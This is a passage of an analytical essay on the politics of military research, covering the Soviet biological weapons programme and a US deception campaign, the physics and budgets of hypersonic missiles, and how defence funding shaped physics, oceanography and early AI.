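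The other was General Yefim Smirnov, a doctor who had directed the military programme since the 1950s. Ovchinnikov's techniques gave him an argument against the officers who wanted to close it. The two men did not have to persuade many people, because Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, disliked military questions and left them to the defence ministry, and very few officers were allowed to know the programme existed.

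Much of this is hearsay. Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected in 1989, said Ovchinnikov had made his case in a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, but Pasechnik had never read it and knew of it only through friends. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists, none of whom had the clearance to know how the top-level decisions were made. Laboratory workers may also overrate a famous scientist's influence. The documents remain secret, and the officers who ran the programme have spoken of it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

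There is some support from an unexpected quarter. In an interview that Zilinskas quotes, a later director of Ovchinnikov's institute praised him for convincing the country's leaders to fund "biosecurity", and dated the resulting decrees to 1973, 1981 and 1985. He presented the work as protection against threats, but he agreed about who had persuaded whom. (The 1973 date also appears in NTI's account. It may refer to a later order than the approval in 1971.)

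Zilinskas lists six causes in all:

1. The programme begun in 1928 gave supporters an existing organisation from which to argue.
2. A large civilian microbiology industry could serve as cover.
3. Leading biologists told the Politburo that the country needed the new techniques to keep up with American weapons work.
4. The armed forces had plenty of money and wanted almost any new military technology that appeared in the West.
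5. The General Staff thought that such weapons might be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
6. The government had a good chance of keeping the work secret.

The domestic view explains the old organisation and the ambitious biologists. The General Staff's reasons are closer to the rivalry view, but it worried mainly about American nuclear strength and the size of China's population. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and one senior planner recalled three General Staff exercises in the Far East for every one in the West. On this evidence, the Soviet military wanted biological weapons mainly to offset its rivals' other strengths, which is a looser form of rivalry than matching a weapon the other side has.

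The programme's results also suggest that it helped biologists more than the military. Leitenberg found no evidence that Soviet biological weapons could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. In 1990, nearly two decades after Ovchinnikov's campaign, the stockpile still contained no genetically modified strains.

### The American deception

The United States may have helped the biologists make their case. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological programme. Leitenberg reports that the CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and that the deception had stopped by the middle of that year.

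The messages could have mattered because they arrived while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were trying to win support, and they seemed to confirm what the two men needed their superiors to believe.

Leitenberg nevertheless concludes that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. He cites interviews with former officials and senior scientists, the absence of any mention of the deception in Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, and the apparent failure of Soviet intelligence to work out where in the United States such a programme could be. The documents are weak evidence because officials wrote them some 15 years after the decision. The interviews are better evidence, but they rely on memory, and the people interviewed may not have seen what Soviet intelligence passed to the General Staff.

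Others have taken the deception more seriously. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether US intelligence had been too clever. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general who secretly worked for the Americans, passed on some of the false reports at about the time the Soviet programme was growing. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas themselves call the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their book, and acknowledge that it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended.

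That belief had other sources too. Former Soviet weapons scientists told interviewers that they all had to attend KGB briefings, where officers said the United States was still working on offensive weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former US weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the American programme was over, but did not necessarily tell their subordinates. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which helped secure money for new weapons.

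The most likely effect of the deception was to give people who already wanted the programme a better argument for it. Without the deception, they would still have had the KGB's briefings, Ovchinnikov's warnings and a general distrust of Nixon. The rivalry view describes what many Soviet scientists and officers heard, and perhaps believed, but the domestic view better explains why they heard it here.

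### Gorbachev and Yeltsin

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, agreed to deep cuts in other weapons but did not end the biological programme. Evidence for this period is better because some internal documents have reached the West. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) published several, which show that Soviet leaders debated how to cover up the programme while Britain and the United States were protesting about it.

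The Politburo's papers mention the programme from November 1986, under the name "Special Problems". Officials proposed to destroy the stockpile and keep everything else, but apparently did not begin destroying it until late 1989. Pasechnik defected that October and told the British how large the programme was. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to close it. The documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed.

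It is less clear why Gorbachev didn't stop the programme. Leitenberg points to his weak position. The Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe was collapsing, food was short in Moscow, several republics wanted independence, and Gorbachev had sought support from hardliners, some of whom tried to overthrow him in August 1991. Military officers also habitually lied to him. NTI adds that the officers in charge had an interest in keeping the programme going, and used its secrecy to avoid scrutiny within the government as foreign pressure grew.

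Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, the leader of newly independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the BWC, and that the work had continued until March of that year. He banned it by decree in April. He also promised to dismiss the officials responsible, who had advised him to keep the programme, but he left them in their posts. The United States and Britain said that it was still running in September. Foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories, so nobody outside Russia knows whether or when the work ended.

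Rivalry does not easily explain these last years. Relations with the United States had greatly improved, the American programme had been closed for two decades, and the Soviet one was now a diplomatic embarrassment. It continued largely because the people who ran it wanted it to, and nobody above them was strong enough or interested enough to insist that it end. Since Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, the Russian government has gone back on Yeltsin's admission and maintained that all the Soviet research was defensive.

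## Hypersonic missiles and whether weapons deliver what was promised

Outsiders could not check what Ovchinnikov told Soviet leaders about genetically engineered weapons. Claims about hypersonic missiles are easier to check, because much of a missile's performance follows from the physics of flight, which researchers can work out without a security clearance. Two researchers did so in 2021 and concluded that American officials had badly exaggerated what the missiles could do.

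### How the missiles fly

A glide vehicle starts out on top of a rocket, like the warhead of a ballistic missile. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, divide its flight into six phases:

1. Boost: the rocket accelerates the glider until the fuel runs out, then drops away.
2. Ballistic flight: the glider coasts above the atmosphere.
3. Re-entry: it falls back into the upper atmosphere.
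4. Pull-up: it slows its descent and levels off.
5. Glide: lift from the air holds it on a nearly level path, and it can roll to turn.
6. Terminal phase: it dives at the target.

A ballistic warhead instead keeps coasting through space, where there is no air to slow it, until it falls on its target.

The glider pays for its lift with drag. In level flight, lift and the centrifugal effect of following the Earth's curve together balance the glider's weight. Tracy and Wright's equations then give a simple rule for how quickly it slows:

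deceleration = (*g* − *v*²/*r*) ÷ (*L*/*D*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *v* is the glider's speed, *r* is its distance from the centre of the Earth, and *L*/*D* is the ratio of lift to drag. They used a ratio of 2.6, based on test flights of the HTV-2, an experimental American glider. At 6 km per second, the glider loses about 1.6 metres per second of speed every second. At 3 km per second it loses about 3.2, because the centrifugal effect is weaker and the glider needs more lift. In their model, a glider that starts at 6 km per second has lost half its speed after 6,000 km. Turning slows it further, since some of the lift then pushes it sideways.

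A hypersonic cruise missile uses a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air flowing through it at supersonic speed. *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024) explains that a rocket must first accelerate the missile to around Mach 4 or 5. Air then passes through the engine in less than a millisecond, and the fuel must mix, ignite and burn in that time. Above Mach 7 or 8, jet-type fuels no longer produce useful thrust. A cruise missile is therefore slower than a long-range glider, but it holds its speed while the fuel lasts and is lighter for the same range. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025), a B-52 bomber could carry four of the US Air Force's ARRW glide missiles, or 20 or more of its planned HACM cruise missiles.

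Supporters say both types can manoeuvre past defences and hit targets that may soon move, such as mobile launchers. Gliders also fly lower than ballistic missiles, so ground radar detects them later. Some supporters go further and claim that hypersonic missiles are nearly invisible to satellites and faster than ballistic missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, a glider's real speed advantage is over aircraft, which would take hours to reach a target that a glider reaches in minutes.

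### Gliders and missile defences

The United States began assessing hypersonic gliders in the early 2000s as a way to hit urgent, well-defended targets deep inside another country. In 2002 it withdrew from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had strictly limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles.

In March 2018 President Putin said that Russia had developed gliders because of that withdrawal. Russia's glider, Avangard, carries a nuclear warhead. Russia tested it successfully in 2016 and 2018, and announced in December 2019 that it had put two Avangard missiles into service.

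The way Russia deploys Avangard makes Putin's explanation fairly believable, even though he had an obvious interest in blaming Washington and the Pentagon says it relies on nuclear deterrence, not missile defence, against Russia's long-range missiles. The missile that launches Avangard can carry six ordinary warheads, but the Congressional Research Service cites reports that it carries only one glider. Giving up six warheads for one makes little sense unless Moscow expects defences that could stop the six. Some American analysts note that Avangard would be useful for a quick first strike even without missile defences, but it is hardly any quicker than the warheads it replaces, so speed alone would not justify the exchange.

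Others expect Russia to deploy too few gliders to add much to its forces. As in Soviet times, rivalry may better explain what kind of weapon Russia builds than how many it builds.

The treaty withdrawal explains China's programme less well. China was never a party, and its main glider missile, the DF-17, has a range of 1,500 to 2,000 km, so it would have to get past American regional defences against shorter-range missiles, which the treaty did not limit. The withdrawal better explains China's long-range work. China has reportedly tested a glider that went into orbit before coming down. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the sensors that watch the north, which would appeal to planners who feared that the United States could destroy most of their nuclear missiles and shoot down the rest. Some analysts think China also worries that American hypersonic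 weapons could be used to destroy those missiles, in which case it is responding to these weapons as well as to American missile defences.

The United States came closest to building gliders in response to its rivals' gliders. In April 2018, a month after Putin's speech, the Pentagon's research chief, Michael Griffin, told the Senate that the country could not threaten China and Russia "in a corresponding manner" and had no defence against their hypersonic weapons. Congress then passed a law to speed up development. But an American glider cannot shoot down a Chinese one, and the Pentagon was slow to decide what it wanted gliders for. In August 2025 it still had no formal programme for buying any hypersonic weapon. The Congressional Research Service said this might mean that the Pentagon had not approved a mission for them or a long-term plan to pay for them.

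The American missiles are also harder to build. Most Russian and Chinese gliders can or may carry nuclear warheads, and one expert quoted by the Congressional Research Service thinks a nuclear glider could be 10 or even 100 times less accurate than a conventional one and still work. American gliders carry conventional warheads, so they have to land very close to the target. This difference may be part of the reason Russia and China were ahead.

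The United States is now also paying for defences against gliders. The Pentagon's 2027 request includes $13.5 billion for them, according to the Congressional Research Service. If Putin's account is right, that money will go towards stopping a weapon that Russia built to beat earlier American defences. This resembles the cycle McNamara described in 1967, and it would be hard to end by treaty, because countries that built gliders to beat missile defences may refuse to limit the gliders unless the defences are limited too.

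### What Tracy and Wright calculated

At the time of the 2021 study, Cameron Tracy worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for arms control, and David Wright was at MIT. They wrote equations for the glider's speed, direction, height and position, and solved them by computer in small steps. To make the comparison fair, they modeled a glider and a ballistic warhead, each 1,000 kg, launched on the same type of rocket.

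They considered two routes for the ballistic warhead. The usual one needs the least energy and climbs to more than 1,000 km. A "depressed trajectory" stays much lower, which makes the path shorter and the flight quicker.

In the model, a glider takes about 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States. This is slightly quicker than a ballistic missile on its usual trajectory and slightly slower than one on a depressed trajectory. Drag keeps slowing the glider, so at longer ranges it falls further behind a missile on a depressed trajectory.

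Tracy and Wright also calculated how visible a glider would be. Ground radar cannot detect a low-flying glider more than a few hundred kilometres away, because the Earth's curve blocks the view. But American and Russian early-warning satellites detect heat. They would detect the launch, because a long-range glider needs as large a rocket as a ballistic missile does, and then the glider itself, because the air heats its surface to well over 1,000°C at high speed. A glider that started at 6 km per second would stay bright enough for the older American satellites to detect for 19 minutes, during which it would cover about three-quarters of its maximum range. The newer satellites could probably detect it for almost the whole glide. By the time they lost it, it would be moving so slowly that it could threaten only an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

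The result for the newer satellites is less certain, because there is little public information about how sensitive they are, so Tracy and Wright used a 2004 estimate for a similar system. The HTV-2 also had a fairly low lift-to-drag ratio. By the rule above, a glider with twice the ratio would slow down half as quickly at any given speed, if its materials could survive the heat. Tracy and Wright accept that gliders can fly underneath interceptors that work only above the atmosphere, and they call gliders an improvement on existing missiles, but not a revolution.

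### Why the claims spread

Tracy and Wright blame the exaggeration on the organisations that develop the missiles. They give two main examples:

- In 2019 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic one could take half as long, depending on where it was launched. But a ballistic missile launched from closer would also arrive sooner.
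- In 2020 the Pentagon's research chief said that hypersonic missiles were at least 20 times dimmer than the targets US satellites could track. According to Tracy and Wright, the comparison was with the exhaust of a large rocket, which is far brighter than it needs to be for a satellite to see it.

Donald MacKenzie argued in his work on missile accuracy that engineers have to win over politicians as well as build hardware. Congress has few independent experts to ask about hypersonic missiles, because nearly everyone in the United States who understands hypersonic flight works for the Pentagon or its contractors, or depends on Pentagon grants.

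Tracy and Wright make a stronger case that the comparisons were misleading than they do about why officials made them. The general did say that the time depended on the launch point, and he may have chosen a bad example. Griffin's testimony suggests that officials were also worried about falling behind. The Air Force was also willing to give up on a disappointing missile. In 2023, after several failed tests, it announced that it would end ARRW, though it wanted to spend the money on another hypersonic missile, HACM.

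Iain Boyd, an aerospace engineer at the University of Colorado who had led government studies of hypersonics, replied in Defense News. He conceded that gliders may be slower than ballistic missiles over long distances and that existing satellites may be able to see them. His main objection was that defenders must also track a glider all the way, whereas they can work out where a ballistic missile will land from the start of its flight. Tracking becomes much harder if many missiles arrive at once. He also noted that Tracy and Wright had studied only long-range weapons. A shorter-range missile at Mach 8 would cover 500 km in just over three minutes, leaving very little time to react.

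The point about range is good, because the main American missiles now in development or production have ranges of roughly 500 to 3,500 km. Boyd's other arguments are weaker. He wrote that the weapons' real performance depends on details nobody can fully discuss in public, which may be true but leaves outsiders unable to check. He also argued that if China and Russia see value in hypersonic weapons, it is no surprise that the Pentagon does too. But if each country judges a weapon by how much its rivals spend on it, they can all be wrong together, as in Koubi's model of a race that starts by mistake.

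### A ballistic missile that can steer

Even if short-range gliders are useful, a ballistic missile with a manoeuvring warhead, which steers after it re-enters the atmosphere, might do the same job. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, found that such warheads, flown on depressed trajectories, have significant advantages over gliders in a wide range of cases. To evade the best defences that work inside the atmosphere, a glider has to stay well above Mach 5 throughout its glide, which affects its weight and range. The United States had already tested manoeuvring warheads.

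Cruise missiles did worse against defences. Wright and Tracy estimate that a weapon must begin its dive at Mach 9 to 10 to evade the latest Patriot interceptors, and scramjets with jet-type fuel cannot reach that speed. If Russian and Chinese defences are about as good as Patriot, HACM would be a poor choice for destroying them at the start of a war, which is one of the main ways the US military intends to use hypersonic weapons.

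Gliders are also more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2023 that hypersonic missiles could cost about a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range with manoeuvring warheads. The extra money mainly buys the ability to fly under interceptors that work above the atmosphere. That ability is valuable to Russia and China because the United States has such interceptors on land and at sea. This is another reason to think their gliders were a response to American missile defences. It is less clear why the United States should pay extra for the same ability.

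Combat has not yet shown whether hypersonic weapons perform as promised. Avangard is a nuclear weapon, and China has not used the DF-17 in war. Russia may have first used its Zircon hypersonic cruise missile in early 2024, according to Wright and Tracy. It has also fired Kinzhal missiles, which it calls hypersonic, at Ukraine since 2022. The Pentagon confirmed that a Patriot battery shot one down in May 2023. The interception showed that Russia had oversold the Kinzhal, but it is weak evidence about gliders, because most analysts regard the Kinzhal as an air-launched ballistic missile. By April 2026 US officers had asked to send the Army's glide missile, Dark Eagle, to the Middle East for possible use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026).

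### Delays and budgets

The American programmes have run late. The Army and Navy share one missile, which the Army calls Dark Eagle or the Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon and the Navy calls Conventional Prompt Strike. The complete missile failed its first test in June 2022, and problems found before launch stopped two more tests in 2023. It then flew successfully twice in 2024 and again in 2025. The Navy had hoped to have it on submarines by 2025. HACM is also behind. The Air Force confirmed only in October 2026 that flight tests had started, and Congress's auditors had reported in July that the schedule had almost no slack left (Trevithick, 2026, *Ship-Killing ARRW Hypersonic Missile Variant Struggling To Get Full Support From Lawmakers*).

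ARRW, which the Air Force had tried to end, went into production in October 2026 under a $694 million contract with Lockheed Martin. Kurth would probably say the government wanted to keep the company's production line busy. But HACM's delays and the military's demand for long-range missiles in the Pacific could explain the change equally well. Senate appropriators would also provide only about a quarter of the $296 million the Air Force requested to start work on an ARRW that can hit moving ships, because they think the funding is premature.

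The Pentagon requested $6.9 billion for hypersonic weapons in fiscal 2025 and $3.9 billion in 2026. It published no comparable total for 2027, when its figure of $37.9 billion also covered defences. The Congressional Research Service traced only $5.4 billion of that to the three programmes below. The $5.4 billion includes $0.45 billion of reconciliation money for the Navy, which the table leaves out.

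| Programme ($ billion, 2027) | Request | House authorisation bill | Senate committee's authorisation bill | House committee's appropriations bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Prompt Strike (Navy) | 2.14 | 2.14 | 1.23 | 1.88 |
| HACM (Air Force) | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.85 |
| Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (Army) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The Senate Armed Services Committee would cut the Navy's purchase from 12 missiles to 6, partly because it saw no justification for the increase in cost. House appropriators cited production delays. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) still puts total funding for hypersonic weapons and test facilities at over $7.5 billion, and the bill also provides $481 million for the Army and Navy to buy new low-cost hypersonic missiles.

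The Army's long-term plan is the hardest to believe. *U.S. Budget Unveils Hypersonic Goals, Blocks Transparency* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Army plans to buy 4,500 of its long-range missiles by fiscal 2031 for $10.1 billion. That is about $2.2 million each, but the missile currently costs roughly $39 million. At the current price, $10.1 billion would buy about 260 missiles.

Mass production makes weapons cheaper, but a 94% reduction is a lot to expect. If the tenth missile costs $39 million and the cost falls by 15% every time total output doubles, the 4,500th would still cost about $9 million. Liang thinks the Army either expects the price to fall dramatically or plans to raise its estimate later.

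The number of missiles planned is also odd. Each Army battery has eight missiles ready to launch and eight spares, so giving one battery to each of the Army's five planned task forces would require 80 missiles. The Navy plans to buy 59 of its version by 2031.

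## Whether military money changes what science studies

Military money can clearly keep a field's experts employed, as it does in hypersonics, but it is harder to tell whether it changes what scientists study. Defence ministries may pull researchers away from questions they would otherwise have pursued. Or they may mostly fund work that scientists already wanted to do, as when Ovchinnikov used Soviet fears of American weapons to get money for modern biology. Historians have debated this most thoroughly for American physics after 1945.

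### Physics after 1945

Paul Forman, a historian of physics, argued in 1987 that military money had reoriented the whole subject. Kaiser (2020), who teaches the history of physics at MIT, summarised Forman's figures in a lecture. Spending on basic physics research in the United States grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949, 96% of the money came from defence-related agencies. By 1954 the figure was 98%, even though Congress had set up a civilian funder, the National Science Foundation, in 1950. (Forman counted the Atomic Energy Commission as defence-related because it made the country's nuclear weapons.)

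Forman thought that military needs and secrecy shaped research on lasers, solid materials and electronics. Physicists believed they were choosing their own problems, but in his view they had only "the illusion of autonomy". Lee DuBridge, later Nixon's science adviser, described basic research as living "from the crumbs that fall from the table of a weapon development program".

Daniel Kevles, another historian, accepted that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957, but argued in *Cold war and hot physics* that physics flourished and diversified as a result. Microelectronics grew, and so did particle physics, which had no obvious military use. Most physicists welcomed the change, and as advisers they influenced the government in turn, for example by helping to speed up the missile programme.

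Neither argument settles the matter, because both historians needed to know what research physicists would have done with the same money from a civilian source. A 98% share doesn't prove that the military steered physics, since an agency that pays for nearly everything will also pay for work that others would have funded. Knowing that physicists were content doesn't help much either, because people can happily study whatever gets funded.

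The closest thing to an answer comes from particular projects. Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War* traces the funding of a two-mile-long particle accelerator at Stanford University. In April 1957, Stanford's physicists asked three federal agencies for $78 million to build it and gave little reason beyond its value to particle physics. The Navy's research office had paid for their four earlier machines, and the physicists privately hoped it would pay again because it interfered less than the Atomic Energy Commission did. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, President Eisenhower asked why the military was funding accelerators at all. His science advisers still backed the Stanford machine, partly for national prestige, and in 1959 Eisenhower announced that he would ask Congress for $100 million.

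Cold War money therefore paid for a machine that physicists had designed for their own purposes, which supports Kevles. Forman's examples came from branches of physics with more obvious military uses, and the evidence there fits his view better. Physics Today's *Cold war science* cites the historian Benjamin Wilson, who traced nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in materials, to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers.

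Nuclear fusion is a mixed case. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, later ran the Atomic Energy Commission and kept its fusion research secret, partly because a working reactor could make material for bombs. But he funded the research generously, and is said to have asked scientists, "How much money can you use?" According to Weisel (2008), in *Properties and Phenomena*, the scientists were trying to build a power source, and they discovered much of the basic physics of very hot gases by working out why their machines kept failing. One of their most useful results, a general method for testing whether such a gas will stay stable, was presented at secret meetings in 1955 but not made public until 1958.

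Weisel also found that practical goals narrowed the field most in the 1970s, when the goal was civilian energy. Some of what critics blame on the military may therefore happen whenever a funder wants something specific.

Later historians have mostly moved away from the idea that military funders determined what researchers concluded. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, point to game theory, which researchers developed to study war but which became important in peace studies and evolutionary biology. They also cite a military-funded project that interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

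Military money may have had a larger effect on which subjects grew. The number of physics doctorates rose about twice as fast after the war as the number in all other fields combined, according to Kaiser's figures. Many young people who might have become chemists or historians became physicists, and this did not require any physicist to take orders.

### What the Navy wanted to know about the sea

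In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes concluded that the US Navy's money affected what oceanographers learned, for better and worse.

The Navy paid oceanographers to study the thermocline, a layer of the sea where the temperature changes quickly with depth, because it wanted to detect submarines with sonar, which works badly near that layer. Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of Oreskes's book *Science on a Mission*, which has the same title, describes how this work helped produce a major theory of deep-ocean circulation. Oreskes credits the Navy with directing attention to a subject that almost everyone else had ignored.

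Marine biology did much worse. Oreskes found that the Navy showed little interest in how its own technology affected sea life. Scientists studied the question more seriously when some of them proposed measuring the ocean's temperature by sending loud sounds across it, and the public demanded to know first how the sounds would affect whales.

The Navy also paid for Alvin, a small research submarine, with underwater warfare and rescue in mind. Scientists later used it to study hot springs on the sea floor, but the Navy's research office would not fund a search for giant squid. Nobody photographed a live one underwater until 2004, according to Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography*.

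The Navy also classified much of the data on the shape of the sea floor. Oreskes argues that this secrecy slowed the acceptance of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Some mapmakers got around the rules by publishing blurred versions of their charts.

Melbourne Briscoe, an oceanographer who had received the Navy research office's money and later handed it out, wrote a hostile review of Oreskes's work. He says the office looked for the best scientists and let them do what they liked. In the early 1970s, he and his colleagues at Woods Hole, a large oceanographic institution in Massachusetts, came across a document explaining the "military relevance" of their work. Officials had made it up so they could fund what the scientists wanted to do. He also thinks Oreskes confuses research the Navy ordered with research it could use. No funder can pay for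 everything, and choosing broad fields of interest is not the same as telling scientists what to do.

The two accounts are more compatible than Briscoe's tone suggests. A scientist who studied ocean currents could be entirely free, while one who wanted to study squid had to find another patron. In the 1950s scientists had hardly any other patron, because the National Science Foundation had little money and chose not to fund what the Navy already funded.

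Paul Fye, the director of Woods Hole, wrote in 1959 that Navy support for physical oceanography had been generous and did not restrict specific research. But he added that because ships and field trips depended partly on military projects, those projects had "invariably influenced to some degree the direction of the research". Briscoe points out that Fye had good reason to say this, since he was asking the National Science Foundation for money at the time. Though that objection is fair, Fye's explanation is plausible because oceanographers can't do much research without ships.

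### What economists have measured

Historians usually study one field at a time and have nothing to compare it with. Economists have tried to solve this problem by comparing places, industries or firms that received different amounts of defence money.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most American wartime research apart from the atomic bomb. It gave firms and universities more than 2,000 contracts for work on radar, electronics, medicine and other fields. Gross and Sampat compared technologies and counties where these contracts produced many patents with those where they produced few. Counties with more wartime research were still producing more patents in the same technologies in the 1970s, and had more high-tech firms and jobs. American invention as a whole also shifted permanently towards the technologies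 the office had funded.

This is the best evidence that military money can change the direction of research and not just the amount. It doesn't show that researchers were confined to military problems, because radar and electronics also had enormous civilian uses. Patents measure inventions, so they are weak evidence of which scientific questions people asked. The office may also have picked technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway, although the comparison between counties makes this less likely to explain the whole result.

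In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used data on industries in wealthy countries and on individual French firms to test whether government R&D money displaces private money or attracts more of it. Because governments may favour industries that are already growing, the economists looked at changes in a country's total defence R&D, which usually have more to do with wars and politics than with any one industry's prospects. They used each industry's usual share of that spending to predict how much of a change would reach it. When government-funded R&D in an industry rose by 10%, firms' own R&D rose by about 4%, or by 5 to 6% in a later version of the study. Firms also hired more researchers, so the money did not simply raise salaries.

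The result contradicts the idea that defence R&D crowds out private research in the same industry, but it provides almost no evidence on whether military money changes what companies study. An aircraft maker that spends more of its own money on research might be designing a quieter airliner or preparing a bid for the next bomber, and the data wouldn't distinguish between them. The study also can't easily show whether the extra researchers would otherwise have worked in another field, such as medicine.

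In *Opening up Military Innovation* (2021), Howell, Rathje and colleagues came closer to examining who chooses the topic by studying US Air Force awards to small firms. Traditionally, the Air Force described the technology it wanted and firms competed to develop it. In 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought might be useful. Because officials scored the proposals, the economists could compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, two groups that should have been much alike.

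Winning an open award made a firm about five percentage points more likely to raise venture capital. It also led to more patents and more ordinary military contracts. Winning a traditional award had no clear effect on any of these, but made the firm more likely to win another award from the same programme. This repeat winning resembles what James Kurth called the "follow-on imperative".

The study suggests that narrow specifications tie firms to the military customer, while open calls bring in work that civilian investors also want. However, open calls attracted younger firms with less defence experience, so the two groups of winners differed from the start. All the winners were small companies selling products, and university laboratories might respond differently.

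### Early artificial intelligence

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, was the main American funder of AI for most of the field's first three decades. It set up a computing office in 1962 under J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who wanted people and computers to work together. He and his successors gave large grants to a few groups and let them choose their own projects. MIT received about $2 million in 1963 for a project that included its AI researchers, and groups at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon also received large grants. The researchers wrote programs that played chess, proved theorems and moved toy blocks, none of which met an immediate military need.

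In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent link to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later. Briscoe says the amendment changed little at the Navy's research office. The amendment could have moved more than $300 million of basic research to the National Science Foundation, but the foundation's budget didn't grow enough to take it on, so the Navy kept paying.

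The amendment seems to have had more effect on AI. In the 1970s DARPA's managers increasingly wanted specific results by specific dates. In 1971 the agency began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. A Carnegie Mellon system roughly met the target in 1976, but the agency did not fund a follow-up for several years. It is hard to say how much Congress caused this, since many people were also disappointed with AI's progress. Britain's civilian research council cut its support for AI in the same decade, after a critical report in 1973.

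In 1983 DARPA launched Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Japan had just announced a large project to build intelligent computers, and the agency wanted to stay ahead of it as well as of the Soviet Union. It promised each armed service something:

- The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself.
- The Air Force would get an electronic assistant for fighter pilots.
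- The Navy would get a system to help commanders manage a battle at sea.

In their history of the programme, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe a disagreement between Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, and Robert Cooper, the agency's director. Kahn mainly wanted to develop chips, parallel computers and AI software that could serve many purposes. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for visible military applications. The plan they agreed on included both.

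The programme did not produce the promised intelligent machines. By 1987 the Army's vehicle could follow a road at up to about 20 km per hour, but it had trouble with shadows and rough ground, and the agency soon ended the project. The spending on general technology was more successful. It supported parallel computers and a new round of speech research, and some of the driving research continued at Carnegie Mellon and contributed to later self-driving cars.

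Defence money therefore probably affected the size of AI research more than its basic questions, at least until the 1970s. The researchers of the 1960s wanted to build thinking machines, and the Pentagon let them. Its later insistence on applications and deadlines influenced how researchers worked. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) cites an earlier study of research on human language, which found that the Pentagon's move from patient funding to competitive benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) changed the field's culture. Benchmarks are now normal throughout AI, including at companies that take no military money.

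### What the Pentagon asks AI researchers for

Widder and colleagues studied what the Pentagon said it wanted. They started with 46,175 calls for research proposals from the US government's grants website, dating from late 2007 to late 2023. Of these, 9,292 came from the Pentagon, and removing files such as budget forms left 7,187 documents. They used software to search the documents and sort them by theme, then read some of them closely, including three long-running series of calls for basic research and a selection from 101 DARPA documents that mentioned AI.

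The calls for basic research often mentioned a product, although such research is supposed to be done without one in mind. A 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports university scientists, asked for ambitious "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army call for basic work on laser sensing suggested that the results could help aim artillery. Another basic research programme was about an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

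The researchers also noticed a recurring argument, which they call "one small problem". Funders praise a technique for its success so far, then justify paying for more research by saying that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions. In calls from 2021, for example, they praised the programs that had mastered chess and Go but doubted that the same method would work on practical problems.

Some of the findings suggest that the Pentagon followed the field as much as it led it. New techniques appeared in its calls shortly after they became popular among academics. In 2017 and 2018 the Pentagon was still sceptical of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. It complained in one call of the method's "crippling fragility", and in several it told applicants not to use it. If the Pentagon had been steering AI research in those years, it would have steered it away from deep learning. From about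 2020 its calls increasingly presented AI as inevitable, while still listing serious flaws.

The clearest sign that military money changes what scientists study is in neuroscience. In 2016 the Bush fellowship's neuroscience topic covered soldiers' resilience to lack of sleep and links between brains and machines that might help people recover from head injuries. In later years the topic was mostly about using the brain as a model for AI, and the brain-machine links were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems.

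Widder and colleagues are openly critical of military research, and they chose documents they found interesting, so their examples don't show how common each pattern is. They also read the calls but not the grants that followed. The military language in a call may be there to satisfy Congress and have little effect on the work, as Briscoe's story about the invented "military relevance" suggests. A stronger test would compare what researchers published under these grants with what similar researchers published with civilian funding.

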